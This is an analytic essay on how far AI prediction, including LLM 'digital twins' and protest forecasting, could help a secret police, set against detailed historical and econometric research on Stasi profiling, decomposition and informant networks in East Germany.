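Asking people whether they intended to have children gave much better predictions than official records did. In a parallel contest, researchers had a survey of only 1,382 people with known outcomes, but it had asked whether and when they wanted children. The best model identified 66 percent of those who had a child, and 91 percent of the people it predicted would have a child did. Part of the gap arose because people who had a child were more common in this sample, but after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for that, the survey model was still no worse than the one using official records. Performance fell sharply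 when they removed the questions about intentions from two of the models.

A dictator would struggle to repeat the Dutch results, because people will tell a survey that they want a baby but will rarely tell the state that they want to overthrow it. Official records mostly don't reveal such intentions, but informants and tapped phones can. The results therefore suggest that prediction works best when it builds on older methods of spying, and is a poor substitute for them.

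Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from luck by simulating couples whose plans they knew perfectly but who might or might not conceive. The best possible F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when both are perfect, was between 0.86 and 0.96. The model using official records scored 0.59, so most of its shortfall from a perfect score came from something other than the luck they simulated. Nobody has made a similar estimate for protest, where chance could easily matter more because people often go or stay home depending on what their friends do that evening.

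### Simulating a particular person

In a different approach, researchers give a language model a person's own words or survey answers and have it answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. This is as close as published research comes to the psychological modeling that people fear from AI. Almost all of the tests measure how well digital twins predict answers to questions, which are easier to collect than data on actions.

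Early results from digital twins were encouraging. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, Park's team divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that twins built from interviews and earlier survey answers scored 0.86 on a large social survey, while models given only demographic details scored 0.74. On economic games, in which people made choices instead of reporting opinions, the score was 0.66. Another project, Twin-2K-500, built twins of about 2,000 people from more than 500 answers each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that these twins reached 71.7 percent accuracy, or 87.7 percent of people's own consistency.

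These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 83 percent. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of people from the Twin-2K-500 project in 19 new studies with those of their twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The twins were 74.8 percent accurate, compared with 74.6 percent for models given only demographic facts, 73.4 percent for a model given no information about the person, and 62.9 percent for random answers. Using 500 of a person's answers therefore improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over using demographic facts such as age, income and politics.

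Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins captured differences between people by correlating the twins' answers to each question with those of the real people. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. The twins roughly predicted what people tend to answer but were poor at predicting who would differ from the rest.

A secret police force needs to predict how individuals differ from the average person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested how well language models do this by subtracting the average answer to each question and measuring how much of the remaining variation the models could predict. Across four datasets, they predicted between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of it. Predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than the language model in all four. When people answered the same questions twice, 61 percent of the variation persisted,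 and most of what the models missed was this stable part rather than random noise. Richer profiles of the respondents helped a little, but the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

Two of their results favor a government trying to predict individuals' behavior. First, an ordinary statistical model that could learn from other people's answers to the same questions predicted two to three times as much of the variation as the language model did. Part of the failure therefore comes from how language models use a profile, and better methods should predict more from the same data. Second, views on policy were easier to infer than anything else. On ten questions about policy support, the language model recovered about a quarter of the stable differences between people on particular questions, compared with less than 1 percent on 29 other questions. But the American profiles included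 each person's party and ideology, which a model would have to infer from other data in a country where people hide their politics.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results than Peng and colleagues. They used freely downloadable models to build twins of 500 members of a German household panel, with more than 900 questions and answers available per person. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from the questions. The German twins answered other questions from the same panel, and a person's answers about work and household finances are quite informative about the rest of their answers in that survey. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, such as whether a person would share a particular news article.

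A test called HugAgent measures how well models infer people's current beliefs and how well they predict what people would think if circumstances changed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about issues such as universal healthcare and public surveillance, according to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026). The best model inferred current beliefs correctly 77.6 percent of the time. When asked what people would think under changed circumstances, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 68.6 percent of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 85.7 percent of the time. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49 percent of the time about whether someone's view would change, though when it correctly predicted a change, it could usually tell the direction. To estimate a potential protester's threshold, in Granovetter's sense,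 police would need to make a very similar prediction about whether new circumstances would change the person's mind.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict the real behavior of 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The models predicted each user's next action from three months of activity in late 2025, covering what users watched, searched for, bought and complained about. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall. On yes-or-no actions such as liking or sharing a video, most models had an F1 score below 40 percent. Giving them a longer history did not reliably help. The models made users too active, too polite and too much alike, and missed the rare and hostile behavior that makes someone unusual. This bias would be a weakness in a police tool, because a dissident's behavior is rare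 and often hostile.

Psychological profiles from public writing do not look much better. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and several older open models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and were least accurate for people with unusually high or low scores. But when GPT-4 was given a person's true personality scores, it could fill in the questionnaire to match, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so the difficulty lay in inferring personality from the posts. A description from somebody who knows the person may therefore help such a system more than years of that person's posts.

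Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved greatly since, so some of the gap between twins and people will probably close. How much is uncertain, because newer models did not reliably beat older ones in the comparison by Ahn and colleagues, and none of these studies gave a model the data a state could collect, such as several years of private messages, movements and contacts. No published test shows how well a current model could predict political behavior from such data.

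### Predicting protests instead of protesters

Forecasting an event is often easier than forecasting a person's behavior, because individual quirks cancel out in a large group. Cantrell and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale. Scores that combined many survey questions were more predictable than the other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02.

In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017), the economists Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu analyzed 13.2 billion posts published between 2009 and 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Millions of the posts discussed protests, and the posts helped to predict specific protests before they happened.

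This is a real forecast of political behavior, and a government that expects a strike can send police or pay the overdue wages without knowing who the strikers are. But forecasting a protest is much easier than identifying an opponent who stays silent. Somebody has to tell many people the time and place of a protest, and reading an announcement takes less inference than guessing a hidden intention. The results also come from before Beijing tightened its control of Weibo, when people still discussed protests there fairly openly.

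The same study's one result about individuals is that posts accusing officials of corruption predicted which officials the authorities would later charge. The posts concerned things the officials had allegedly already done, so this is identifying suspects rather than predicting their behavior. The information came from people willing to denounce somebody in public, so it is more like an informant's report than a psychological model.

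Forecasts of events also have limits. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that China's surveillance system, built to identify individuals, struggled to contain the protests of November 2022. Many people in several cities shared the same frustration, which removing known activists could not have resolved.

### Learning from censored data

Weibo was useful to Qin and colleagues because people discussed things openly there, so a government that suppresses open discussion may weaken its own forecasts. The political scientist Eddie Yang develops this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2026). People who fear punishment write less of what they think, which leaves fewer honest examples for a system trained on their words.

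In an earlier paper, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Margaret Roberts showed one way that censorship gets into software. They trained the same kind of language software on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Baidu Baike, which operates under Chinese censorship, and Wikipedia, which does not. The software trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with more negative terms, and the difference carried over when Yang and Roberts used the software to judge the tone of news headlines. The experiment did not test predictions about anybody's behavior.

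Fear also keeps the silent opponents, on whom Kuran's argument depends, out of a model's examples of dissidents, which could greatly reduce the share of opponents it finds. In a hypothetical city with 100 open dissidents, all known to the police, and 900 opponents who have never spoken out, a model trained on the known cases might recognize 80 percent of the open dissidents but only 10 percent of the silent opponents. If the police tested it on known dissidents, they would measure its recall as 80 percent, but its recall across all 1,000 opponents would be 17 percent. The police would have trouble noticing the error because their records list the silent opponents as loyal citizens, and the model learns from those records that people like them are harmless.

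A government can reduce the problem by using language models trained on uncensored text from abroad, which should help software understand criticism. It can also read private messages, where people are less careful, or use data on their movements and purchases. But none of these methods supplies the missing examples of silent opponents. The police would have to find some of them by other means, such as informants, before a model could learn what they have in common.

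## How the Stasi profiled individuals and used the profiles

The Stasi had plenty of informants and its own psychologists, and its officers recorded suspects' habits, fears and friendships in files that historians can now read. Its profiling is probably the closest historical case to the psychological modeling that people fear from AI, although it relied on human labor rather than software.

### From a suspicion to a case

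The Stasi kept two main kinds of file on suspects. The *Operative Personenkontrolle* (OPK), introduced in 1971, was a preliminary check. The *Operativer Vorgang* (OV) was a full case, in which officers gathered evidence against a person or group and could take covert action. Knowing someone who had already attracted the Stasi's attention was usually enough to prompt a check, according to *Gesundheitliche Langzeitfolgen von SED-Unrecht* (Strauß, Frommer and colleagues, 2024), a book on the health of people the East German state persecuted.

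Under the Stasi's rules, reproduced in GVOON's *Richtlinie 1/81* (1981), the officer assigned to a check also kept its file. He tried to learn which circles the person moved in and whether the person was politically reliable and might make a good informant. Of the four tasks, these checks mostly served the task of finding people.

Strauß and colleagues reprint the Stasi's own figures for 1988. The last row below is an estimate, calculated by dividing the average number of open files by the average number opened or closed that year.

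| 1988 | Checks (OPK) | Full cases (OV) |
|---|---|---|
| Newly opened | 7,097 | 1,660 |
| Worked on during the year | 19,169 | 4,543 |
| Closed | 7,908 | 1,750 |
| Average time open | about 19 months | about 20 months |

Officers found nothing to confirm their suspicion in 87.5 percent of the checks that closed in 1988. They turned about one in twelve (8.5 percent, or about 670) into full cases and marked the subjects of another 4 percent, about 320, as possible informants. This is a modest hit rate for a service that searched among the contacts of known suspects and defined enemies so broadly that even applying to leave the country could make someone a target. The same book's claim that checks mostly ended in a full case or an arrest can't be right for 1988.

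But the errors probably did the regime little harm, because officers ran these checks in secret and most of the roughly 6,900 people they cleared presumably never knew.

A full case began with an opening report that described the suspect's family, education and work, listed the criminal laws the suspect might have broken, and set a goal. In 1981 the Stasi opened a case on Lothar Rochau, a church youth worker in Halle-Neustadt. Its goals were to gather evidence for a prosecution, discover his plans early enough to block them, see whether he could be led into committing crimes, reduce his influence on young people, and get him transferred. Officers assigned five informants to him, some to collect evidence and others to get closer to his inner circle.

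The Stasi's goal of discovering Rochau's plans comes closest to predicting an individual's behavior, but the Stasi meant to learn them by placing people near him who could hear what he intended.

Officers then wrote a plan of action and, eventually, proposed how to close the case. According to the Stasi Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, they could propose a prosecution, recruit the suspect as an informant or turn to decomposition, and they were supposed to drop the case if the evidence did not support the suspicion. In 1988, about 490 closed cases, or 28 percent, led to a criminal investigation.

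### What went into a profile

A Stasi captain, Joachim Tischendorf, wrote a thesis on using decomposition against artists and writers. He argued that officers first needed detailed knowledge of the main suspects and the people around them, including their character, health and ability to cope with strain. He also wanted to know which members of a circle the state could win back, and whether any might become informants or witnesses.

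Officers often asked informants more mundane questions. In a case code-named "Spinne" (spider), which Strauß and colleagues quote, they asked when the man got up, where he parked, whether he had a garage, which cigarettes he smoked and whether he had ever driven after drinking. Location data and card payments could now answer several of these questions without an informant. Officers probably asked about driving after drinking because an offense would have given them leverage over him.

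Officers also looked for weaknesses such as anxiety, vanity, heavy drinking or gambling. When they found nothing they could use, they made something up. This limited the value of an accurate profile, because a false rumor of an affair could ruin a marriage. Knowing the person still helped officers invent rumors that friends and colleagues would believe.

The Stasi mostly used these profiles to tailor its actions to a person, but its teachers also thought that they could predict behavior. *Tabellarische Übersicht ausgewählter Akten/Bestände aus dem Bundesarchiv, Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv* (Guski-Leinwand, 2023), a table of archive files, summarizes a 1963 lecture in which a Major Felber told officers that someone who knew a person's personality could create conditions that would bring out particular reactions. Testing this strong claim would require a record of what officers expected each person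 to do and what the person then did, and nobody seems to have published one.

### Operative psychology

The Stasi called its version of psychology "operative psychology". According to Sigmund Freud University in Vienna, which ran a research project on it from 2020 to 2024, the Stasi taught it in strict secrecy from 1965 to 1990 at its college in Potsdam, which was officially a law school.

The early teaching mixed Marxism with the theory of reflexes. Felber described thoughts and feelings as the brain's reflection of the outside world, so a person's outlook would change with his surroundings. He also told officers that no two personalities are alike, and warned them against treating behavior as a simple set of reactions. They were to study a person's past and present circumstances before judging him, and to infer his beliefs from his actions.

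In the 1960s East German psychologists also took up cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. According to *Zur Regulation des Aussageverhaltens* (Wieser, 2025), the ruling party hoped cybernetics would help managers regulate the human factor in production, and wanted the same kind of knowledge for its secret police. From the 1970s the college regularly sent its psychology teachers to study at ordinary universities. Their fellow students did not know who they were, according to Uwe Wolfradt, a psychologist at the University of Halle, cited in *Psychology for the Stasi* (Münch, 2020).

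The department employed only 16 people over its whole existence. Students on the main degree course spent 131 hours on the subject, about 5 percent of the curriculum, and learned the basics of personality, motivation and social psychology. Most officers had never studied any psychology, and even in 1988 only about 21 percent of full-time staff had the school certificate required for university.

Officers were supposed to use what they learned to question prisoners, to recruit and manage informants, and to carry out decomposition.

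Interrogation mattered because the Stasi could not use much of its evidence in court. Officers had often obtained it illegally, or using it would have exposed an informant, so they needed a confession. One former officer recalled that they knew almost everything but still often took weeks or months to get a solid confession. The Stasi had largely solved the problem of learning about people, but it still found influencing them hard.

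Psychology helped officers judge whether a candidate would make a suitable informant, but access seems to have mattered at least as much. Under the Stasi's rules for full cases, which the Stasi Mediathek has published, officers were to favor informants who already had contact with the suspects. Most informants cooperated out of conviction, fewer for money and very few because of blackmail. They typically served for six to ten years or longer. For *The Stasi legacy*, Miller (1997) interviewed ten former informants and describes their handlers as acting as friend, admirer, therapist, mentor and accomplice.

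Personal bonds like these probably kept informants talking, but that doesn't mean the reports were true. An informant who wants to please an officer has a reason to exaggerate, and an officer who likes his informant has a reason not to check. Wieser has written elsewhere about "fraternization" as a problem in work with informants.

### Decomposition and the case of Reiner Kunze

Directive 1/76, which took effect on January 1, 1976, set the first standard rules for decomposition. According to the Stasi Mediathek, decomposition aimed to split up, paralyze and disorganize opponents, and to isolate them from each other and from everyone else. Officers might damage a person's reputation, arrange failures at work, or create distrust within a group. Their targets were mostly independent peace, environmental and human rights groups, active Christians and people who had applied to leave the country.

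The Stasi adopted these methods largely for diplomatic reasons. East Germany had joined the United Nations in 1973 and signed the Helsinki Final Act, with its human rights commitments, in 1975. *Zersetzung* (2024), by Brandenburg's commissioner for the legacy of the dictatorship (LAkD), explains that the country was by then under closer Western observation, and the government wanted its repression to look less brutal. Decomposition also let the Stasi act against well-known critics without making martyrs of them.

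This complicates Steinert's theory that police turn to silent repression when they become better informed. Diplomacy explains why the whole country changed course in the mid-1970s but not why some counties relied on decomposition more than others, so both explanations could be partly right.

The file on the writer Reiner Kunze, code-named "Lyrik" (poetry), is one of the best-known cases. *Gesundheitliche Langzeitfolgen von Zersetzung in der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik* (Marheinecke, Maltusch et al., 2024) summarizes it from the published files and a later account. The Stasi opened the case after Kunze left the ruling party in protest in 1968. It set several informants on him, among them Ibrahim Böhme, whom Kunze regarded as a close friend and a fellow critic of the regime. Officers also read the family's mail, installed a listening device and watched their summer house.

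Most of the early pressure fell on Kunze's career. Publishers stopped reissuing his books, and he could give few public readings outside churches. When officials allowed one, they picked the audience, which criticized him harshly. His wife, an orthodontist, could not get promoted. In 1973 a doctor diagnosed Kunze with exhaustion, which the Stasi knew by 1976 at the latest, when officers secretly read his medical records. After he published *Die wunderbaren Jahre* (*The Wonderful Years*), the police arrested people he knew or questioned them for up to 19 hours, and the couple received letters meant to make them feel ashamed and guilty. At the end of 1976 Böhme reported that the couple were at the end of their physical strength. They left the country in 1977, under threat of arrest, and the Stasi planned to keep damaging his reputation in the West.

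It is hard to say how much the profile contributed. A state that controls publishing can block a writer's career without knowing anything about his personality. The letters and the use of Kunze's medical records required more personal knowledge, and the officers learned from Böhme's reports whether the pressure was working. But Kunze went on writing for most of a decade, and a conventional threat of prison finally made the family leave.

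### How many people the Stasi targeted

Historians estimate that the number of people who suffered decomposition had four to five digits, or anywhere from a few thousand to nearly 100,000. The estimate comes from a 1999 study by Sonja Süß that researchers still cite. Wolfradt, in Münch, says such measures were rare compared with the Stasi's operations as a whole.

Broader definitions give much larger numbers. One historian estimates that up to 200,000 people faced political restrictions at work or in education. In a 2022 survey in the state of Thuringia, 10.7 percent of respondents said they had experienced some kind of quiet repression, such as surveillance, harassment or obstacles at work. *The long arm of repression* reports that some form of repression personally affected 15 percent of former East German residents. Even 10 percent of the population would have been 1.6 million people.

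People who remember being watched or held back at work may have been dealing with a hostile boss, a party official or the ordinary police, none of whom needed a Stasi file. Others never learned that the Stasi was behind what happened to them. Far fewer people have been formally recognized as victims than remember such treatment. Four German states told researchers they had recognized fewer than 120 victims of decomposition between them. Applicants have to prove what happened, which is difficult because the Stasi designed the method to leave few traces.

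The Stasi worked on 4,543 full cases in 1988, some of them against groups, and only some led to decomposition. If 1988 was a typical year and full cases lasted about 20 months on average, the Stasi could have closed roughly 20,000 between 1976 and 1989. It therefore seems plausible that thousands or low tens of thousands of people were subjected to decomposition. A total near 100,000 would require a very broad definition.

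### What it did to people and groups

Researchers in Rostock interviewed 57 people who had experienced decomposition, according to a 2024 review by Marheinecke and colleagues. At some point in their lives, 40 percent had suffered a mood disorder such as depression and 47 percent an anxiety disorder, compared with 9 and 15 percent in a national survey. The gap is smaller than it looks because the national figures cover only the previous twelve months. The participants were also volunteers, and people with serious problems may have been either more eager to take part or less able to.

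A later experiment illustrates that second difficulty. *Long-term psychobiological stress responses following soft political repression* (Marheinecke, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared 49 people who reported quiet repression in East Germany with 51 who did not. The stress test was a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel. Among those who took it, the people who reported repression felt more stressed, but their heart rates and levels of the stress hormone cortisol were similar to the others'. However, 20 of the 49 did not take the test, for health reasons or by choice, compared with four of the 51. Those 20 had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and trauma than the people who took it.

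The 20 reported about as much repression as the 29 who completed the test, so the amount of repression did not explain who was still suffering. Marheinecke and colleagues suggest that committed activists may have expected trouble and made sense of it, whereas people the Stasi seemed to pick at random were left with uncertainty and self-doubt. If they are right, decomposition may have done the most harm to the people who posed the least threat to the regime. Some participants in the German studies said it had not troubled them much even at the time.

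These studies measure health decades later, which is only a rough guide to what a secret police force cares about, whether a person stops organizing. Many victims did not suspect the Stasi and blamed friends, relatives or themselves for what was happening, which fits Steinert's point that secret methods cause less resentment than arrests.

There is less evidence about groups. Women for Peace, an East Berlin group that opposed a law allowing the army to conscript women, expected arrests in 1983 and rehearsed interrogations with the help of a psychotherapist. The Stasi arrested four members that December. Six weeks later the party leadership ordered their release after protests in East and West, and many members continued their activism in other groups. One founder later said the rehearsals had helped her and encouraged her not to give up any names. The case concerns arrest and interrogation,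 and foreign pressure decided much of the outcome. But it is also an example of targets adapting by using psychology themselves.

Most East Germans never had a profile of this kind. Miller writes that the majority were never under direct surveillance, yet many people censored their own conversations because they thought the Stasi was everywhere. Fear of informants had this effect across the whole population without officers needing to understand anyone's personality.

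### Whether the psychology worked

The psychologists Andreas Maercker and Susanne Guski-Leinwand treat the Stasi as a case study in how secret services abuse psychology. Their 2018 paper, *Psychologists' involvement in repressive "Stasi" secret police activities in former East Germany*, describes how the department of operative psychology was organized and what it did. The Stasi plainly used psychology in interrogation, recruitment and decomposition, but the Vienna project on operative psychology lists the practical effectiveness of this knowledge among the questions still unanswered.

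There are good reasons to doubt how much psychology added to the Stasi's work. Wieser notes that researchers have often called the Stasi's psychology teaching superficial. In a 1967 thesis from the Stasi's college, an officer complained that interrogators relied on experience and applied it by feel. According to a 1988 teaching booklet, psychology offered no recipe for making every prisoner confess, and its benefit was partly a better way of sorting practical experience. This sounds like ordinary police work described in scientific terms. Wolfradt also warns against overstating the role of operative psychology and points out that it could not prevent the end of East Germany.

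Wieser adds that the department's job was to train officers who were new to psychology, so its shallow teaching was not necessarily useless. Even a simple habit, such as studying a person before acting, might have improved an officer's work. Testing this would require comparing trained and untrained officers on similar cases, and nobody has reported doing so. On the present evidence, the informants and the state's control over jobs, travel and publishing probably mattered much more than the psychology.

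### The labor one case took

The table's figures imply that about 14,500 files, counting both preliminary checks and full cases, were open at any time in 1988. The Stasi had about 91,000 staff in 1989, or about six for each file, but the average number working on a file was far lower because staff also spied abroad, watched the borders and guarded buildings. One officer could probably handle several preliminary checks at once.

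A full case took more work. If each of the five informants in Rochau's case met an officer every two weeks, and each meeting took the officer four hours including travel and the report, the meetings would have taken 520 hours a year, about a quarter of one person's working time. In a case like Kunze's, officers also had to listen to conversations picked up by a device. Hearing eight hours of talk a day would have taken another 2,920 hours a year, or nearly one and a half full-time jobs. Reading mail, watching a summer house and writing plans would have added to this. A heavily monitored family could easily have occupied two or three officers full-time, besides the informants and the officials at publishing houses and clinics who did what the Stasi wanted.

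The approval rules slowed decomposition further. A senior department head had to approve each plan, and plans against groups or prominent people went to the minister or his deputy.

On these assumptions, listening accounts for about 85 percent of the hours spent on meetings and listening. A computer could now transcribe and search the recordings for almost nothing, and it could also draft the profile. But only people close to Kunze could pass on what he told them in confidence. According to the Stasi Mediathek, only about 3,900 of the Stasi's roughly 189,000 informants in 1989 belonged to the category that worked directly on suspected enemies. The police would still be short of informants like Böhme, unless they could now read in private messages what he heard in conversation.

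## What informants changed across East German counties

Some East German counties had more than eight times as many informants per resident as others. Researchers have used these differences to estimate what a government gains from having more people close to its suspects, which cannot be estimated from a single case such as Reiner Kunze's.

### How many informants there were

The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs counted about 189,000 Stasi informants in 1989 and 620,000 over the Stasi's whole history, according to *Citizen Spies* (2008), a report by the German broadcaster DW. Claims that half a million or more were active in 1989 may come from confusing the two totals.

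Steinert cites a ratio of one informant for every 89 citizens in the 1980s, a density that only North Korea has since exceeded. About 53 percent of the East German informants were ordinary informants, 19 percent were loyal officials and 18 percent provided logistical support.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) counts only the informants who actively spied. On average they made up 0.38 percent of a county's residents, with a range from 0.12 to 1.03 percent. The share varied partly because each Stasi district office chose how to secure its own territory. Historians cannot fully explain those choices. Cottbus had relatively more informants than Magdeburg or Berlin, perhaps because it bordered Poland or because its officers were unusually zealous.

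### Informants per suspect

For each county, Steinert compared the number of informants at the end of one year with the number of residents who went to prison for political offenses the next year. His prison figures come from the Stasi's own database, cover 1984 to 1988, and include people convicted of trying to leave the country illegally.

He first divided the number of informants by the number of residents. But many informants could still learn little about each suspect if their county had many suspects too. So he also divided the number of informants by the number of open preliminary checks (OPK).

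The number of informants per suspect is the nearest historical measure of how deeply a secret police force knew individuals. Studies of civil wars usually have to guess how much a government knows from factors such as forest cover or whether soldiers and villagers share an ethnicity, but Steinert could count the informants and the people they might be reporting on. The Stasi's figures for 1988 imply that about 12,000 checks on suspects were open at any time, or about 55 per county. A county of roughly average size, with 75,000 people, would have had about 285 active informants, or roughly five per suspect.

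Most of those five informants had probably never met the suspect, so the ratio is a crude measure. It also rises when an office opens fewer checks, so an office that has little to investigate or does little work looks well informed. Informants per resident does not have this flaw. Reassuringly, both measures gave the same result for imprisonment.

Even a perfect version of the ratio would measure how well the police knew people, not how well they could predict what people would do. Five acquaintances can identify a woman to the police as someone who despises the government and has applied to leave, but their reports would not by themselves establish whether she will join a demonstration next spring.

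Stasi officers called dissidents "negative-hostile", which implied that a bad attitude could turn into hostile action at any time, so deciding to arrest somebody involved a rough forecast of what that person would do. But Steinert's data record only what the Stasi did to people, so they cannot show whether the people it left alone stayed quiet or whether those it imprisoned would have caused trouble.

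### Fewer prisoners

Counties with more informants sent fewer people to prison for political offenses the following year, whether Steinert counted informants per resident or per suspect. He estimates that highly infiltrated counties had about five fewer imprisonments than counties with low infiltration, but does not state the unit. Since he adjusts imprisonments for population and maps them per 100,000 residents, he probably means five per 100,000 residents a year, or about four people in a county of 75,000.

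A commission of the German parliament estimated that East Germany imprisoned between 200,000 and 250,000 people for political reasons from 1949 to 1989. That averages roughly 30 to 37 per 100,000 residents a year, so five fewer would be a reduction of about a seventh. The average includes the harsh early years, so the reduction may have been a larger share in the 1980s.

The result held when Steinert controlled for the number of full cases (OV), a measure of how much opposition the Stasi saw, and for local industry, housing and the uprising of 1953. It also held when he accounted for tapped calls and bugged apartments, and when he left out Leipzig in 1988, which had exceptionally many political prisoners.

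But the evidence comes mostly from comparing counties with each other, because informant numbers hardly changed within them. Differences between counties account for 98 percent of the variation in informant numbers, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when a county gains informants. Any lasting difference that the controls miss, such as a harsher local court, could produce the same pattern.

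Lichter and colleagues compared arrests and informants in the same years and found a slightly positive, mostly unsystematic relationship. They were checking whether arrests explained their other results, not testing Steinert's theory, and they warn that the records classify offenses inconsistently. Still, whether the relationship is positive or negative seems to depend on how researchers sort the offenses and which controls they use, which makes Steinert's finding less secure than it appears from his own checks.

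Steinert thinks the finding may apply only to governments that already know a great deal about their citizens. That would make it compatible with Xu's opposite result in China, where better surveillance went with more arrests.

### Weaker evidence on decomposition

Steinert's theory also predicts that well-informed police will turn from arrests to covert harassment, known as decomposition. Counties with more informants per resident did record more decomposition measures the following year. The link with informants per suspect was weaker, and it disappeared when he filled in missing data with statistical estimates.

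Neither link was statistically significant in models that also used changes within counties over time. The result also lost significance when he accounted for the dependence between different years of data from the same county. The estimates stayed positive in both checks, so the theory may be right, but the evidence for it is weak.

The study's most relevant finding for psychological profiles is that decomposition followed informants per resident more closely than informants per suspect. If deep knowledge of individuals made such harassment possible, the opposite should have been true. One possible reason is that a single well-placed friend, like Böhme in Kunze's case, was more useful than several distant acquaintances. Another is that energetic offices recruited more informants and also harassed more people, without one causing the other.

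### Using West German television to look for a cause

Because the Stasi placed more informants where it expected trouble, Steinert also used the strength of the West German television signal as an instrumental variable. Reception affected how much opposition the Stasi perceived in a county, and therefore how many informants it used there. With this method, too, more informants were associated with fewer prisoners.

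But television may also have affected imprisonment by showing people life in the West, which could have made them keener to leave or more content to stay at home and watch. Steinert controls for local dissent using the Stasi's files, arguing that the Stasi registered everyone it suspected. However, these files contain only the dissent that officers noticed.

Television may also have changed who became an informant. Piotrowska (2020), in *The Price of Collaboration*, argues that Western broadcasts could make people less willing to inform while making the Stasi want more informants, so the number of informants could rise or fall. She found that informants received rewards worth about 70 marks more per year in areas that received the broadcasts. If the Stasi had to pay more to recruit people there, it may have recruited different people, whose reports may have been better or worse. Steinert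 calls his television result "suggestive evidence", which seems fair.

### Whether informants informed or intimidated

A simpler explanation for the link between informants and fewer prisoners could be that informants frightened people into behaving, which left the police with fewer people to arrest.

Steinert replies that this would require people to have noticed that their county had more informants than others, but many learned only after the archives opened that the Stasi had spied on them. A man held in the Stasi's Erfurt prison from 1982 to 1984 told him that people knew who the informants were "only in exceptional cases".

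This is only partly convincing. A factory worker can notice that remarks made in the canteen keep reaching the authorities without knowing any informant's name. Lichter and colleagues found that people in districts with more informants later made more requests to see their Stasi files, even after accounting for two signs of local opposition. D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022), in *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, found that people from counties with more informants were more likely to say in a 2018 survey that someone had denounced them to the Stasi. Many could have read their files by then, so their answers do not show what they knew in 1985.

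The 1990 elections are better evidence because citizens could not read their Stasi files until 1992. Lichter and colleagues found that turnout in 1990 was lower in counties with more informants, which suggests that people had already felt the heavier surveillance under the old regime.

Steinert's control for the number of full cases doesn't resolve this either, because counties with the same number of full cases can have different numbers of real opponents. Suppose two counties have 20 full cases each. The first has many informants, who uncover 80 percent of its real opponents, and the second has few, who uncover 40 percent. The first county then has 25 real opponents and the second has 50, so the first may well imprison fewer people even if its police are no better at sparing the innocent.

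Steinert points out that surveillance goes with fewer political prisoners whether informants worked by separating opponents from harmless people or by frightening people. That may be all a ruler cares about, especially since Steinert and Dworschak (2022) found that political imprisonment in East Germany made protest more likely in 1989. But the explanation affects how valuable it is to know about individuals. In the first case, better knowledge from any source, including a predictive model, might have the same effect. In the second, informants' reports mattered less than everyone's expectation that they were there.

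### What informants cost in the long run

Lichter and colleagues studied how Stasi surveillance affected East Germans after the agency was gone. They compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government set laws and economic policy for every district, but each district's Stasi office chose its own surveillance strategy, so neighboring counties could have similar economies and very different numbers of informants. To exclude purely local influences, they used the average informant density in the rest of a county's district as an instrument for the county's own density. They then followed respondents to a survey that began in June 1990, assigning each person to the county where they had lived in 1989.

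The table gives the estimated effect of one standard deviation more informants, or about 140 more per 100,000 residents.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
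| Monthly income of people in work | 84 euros lower, about 5 percent |
| Education | 0.28 years less |

Informant density within these pairs of counties was unrelated to unemployment, self-employment or voter turnout in the 1920s and 1930s, which supports the design. But neighbors in different districts differed in informant density by only 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for neighbors in the same district. The comparison also covers only 14 districts, and the effect on self-employment fell just short of statistical significance in two tests designed for small numbers of districts.

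The effect on income looks too large for informants alone to have caused it. If 45,000 of every 100,000 residents have jobs, a loss of 84 euros a month each comes to about 45 million euros a year, or more than 300,000 euros for each additional informant. Either the estimate is too high, or the number of informants also reflects everything else that an active Stasi office did, such as keeping people out of university. Lichter and colleagues favor the second explanation and treat informant density as a measure of the Stasi's whole presence. They also calculate that the Stasi could explain up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany, but this requires extrapolating to a county with no informants, which did not exist.

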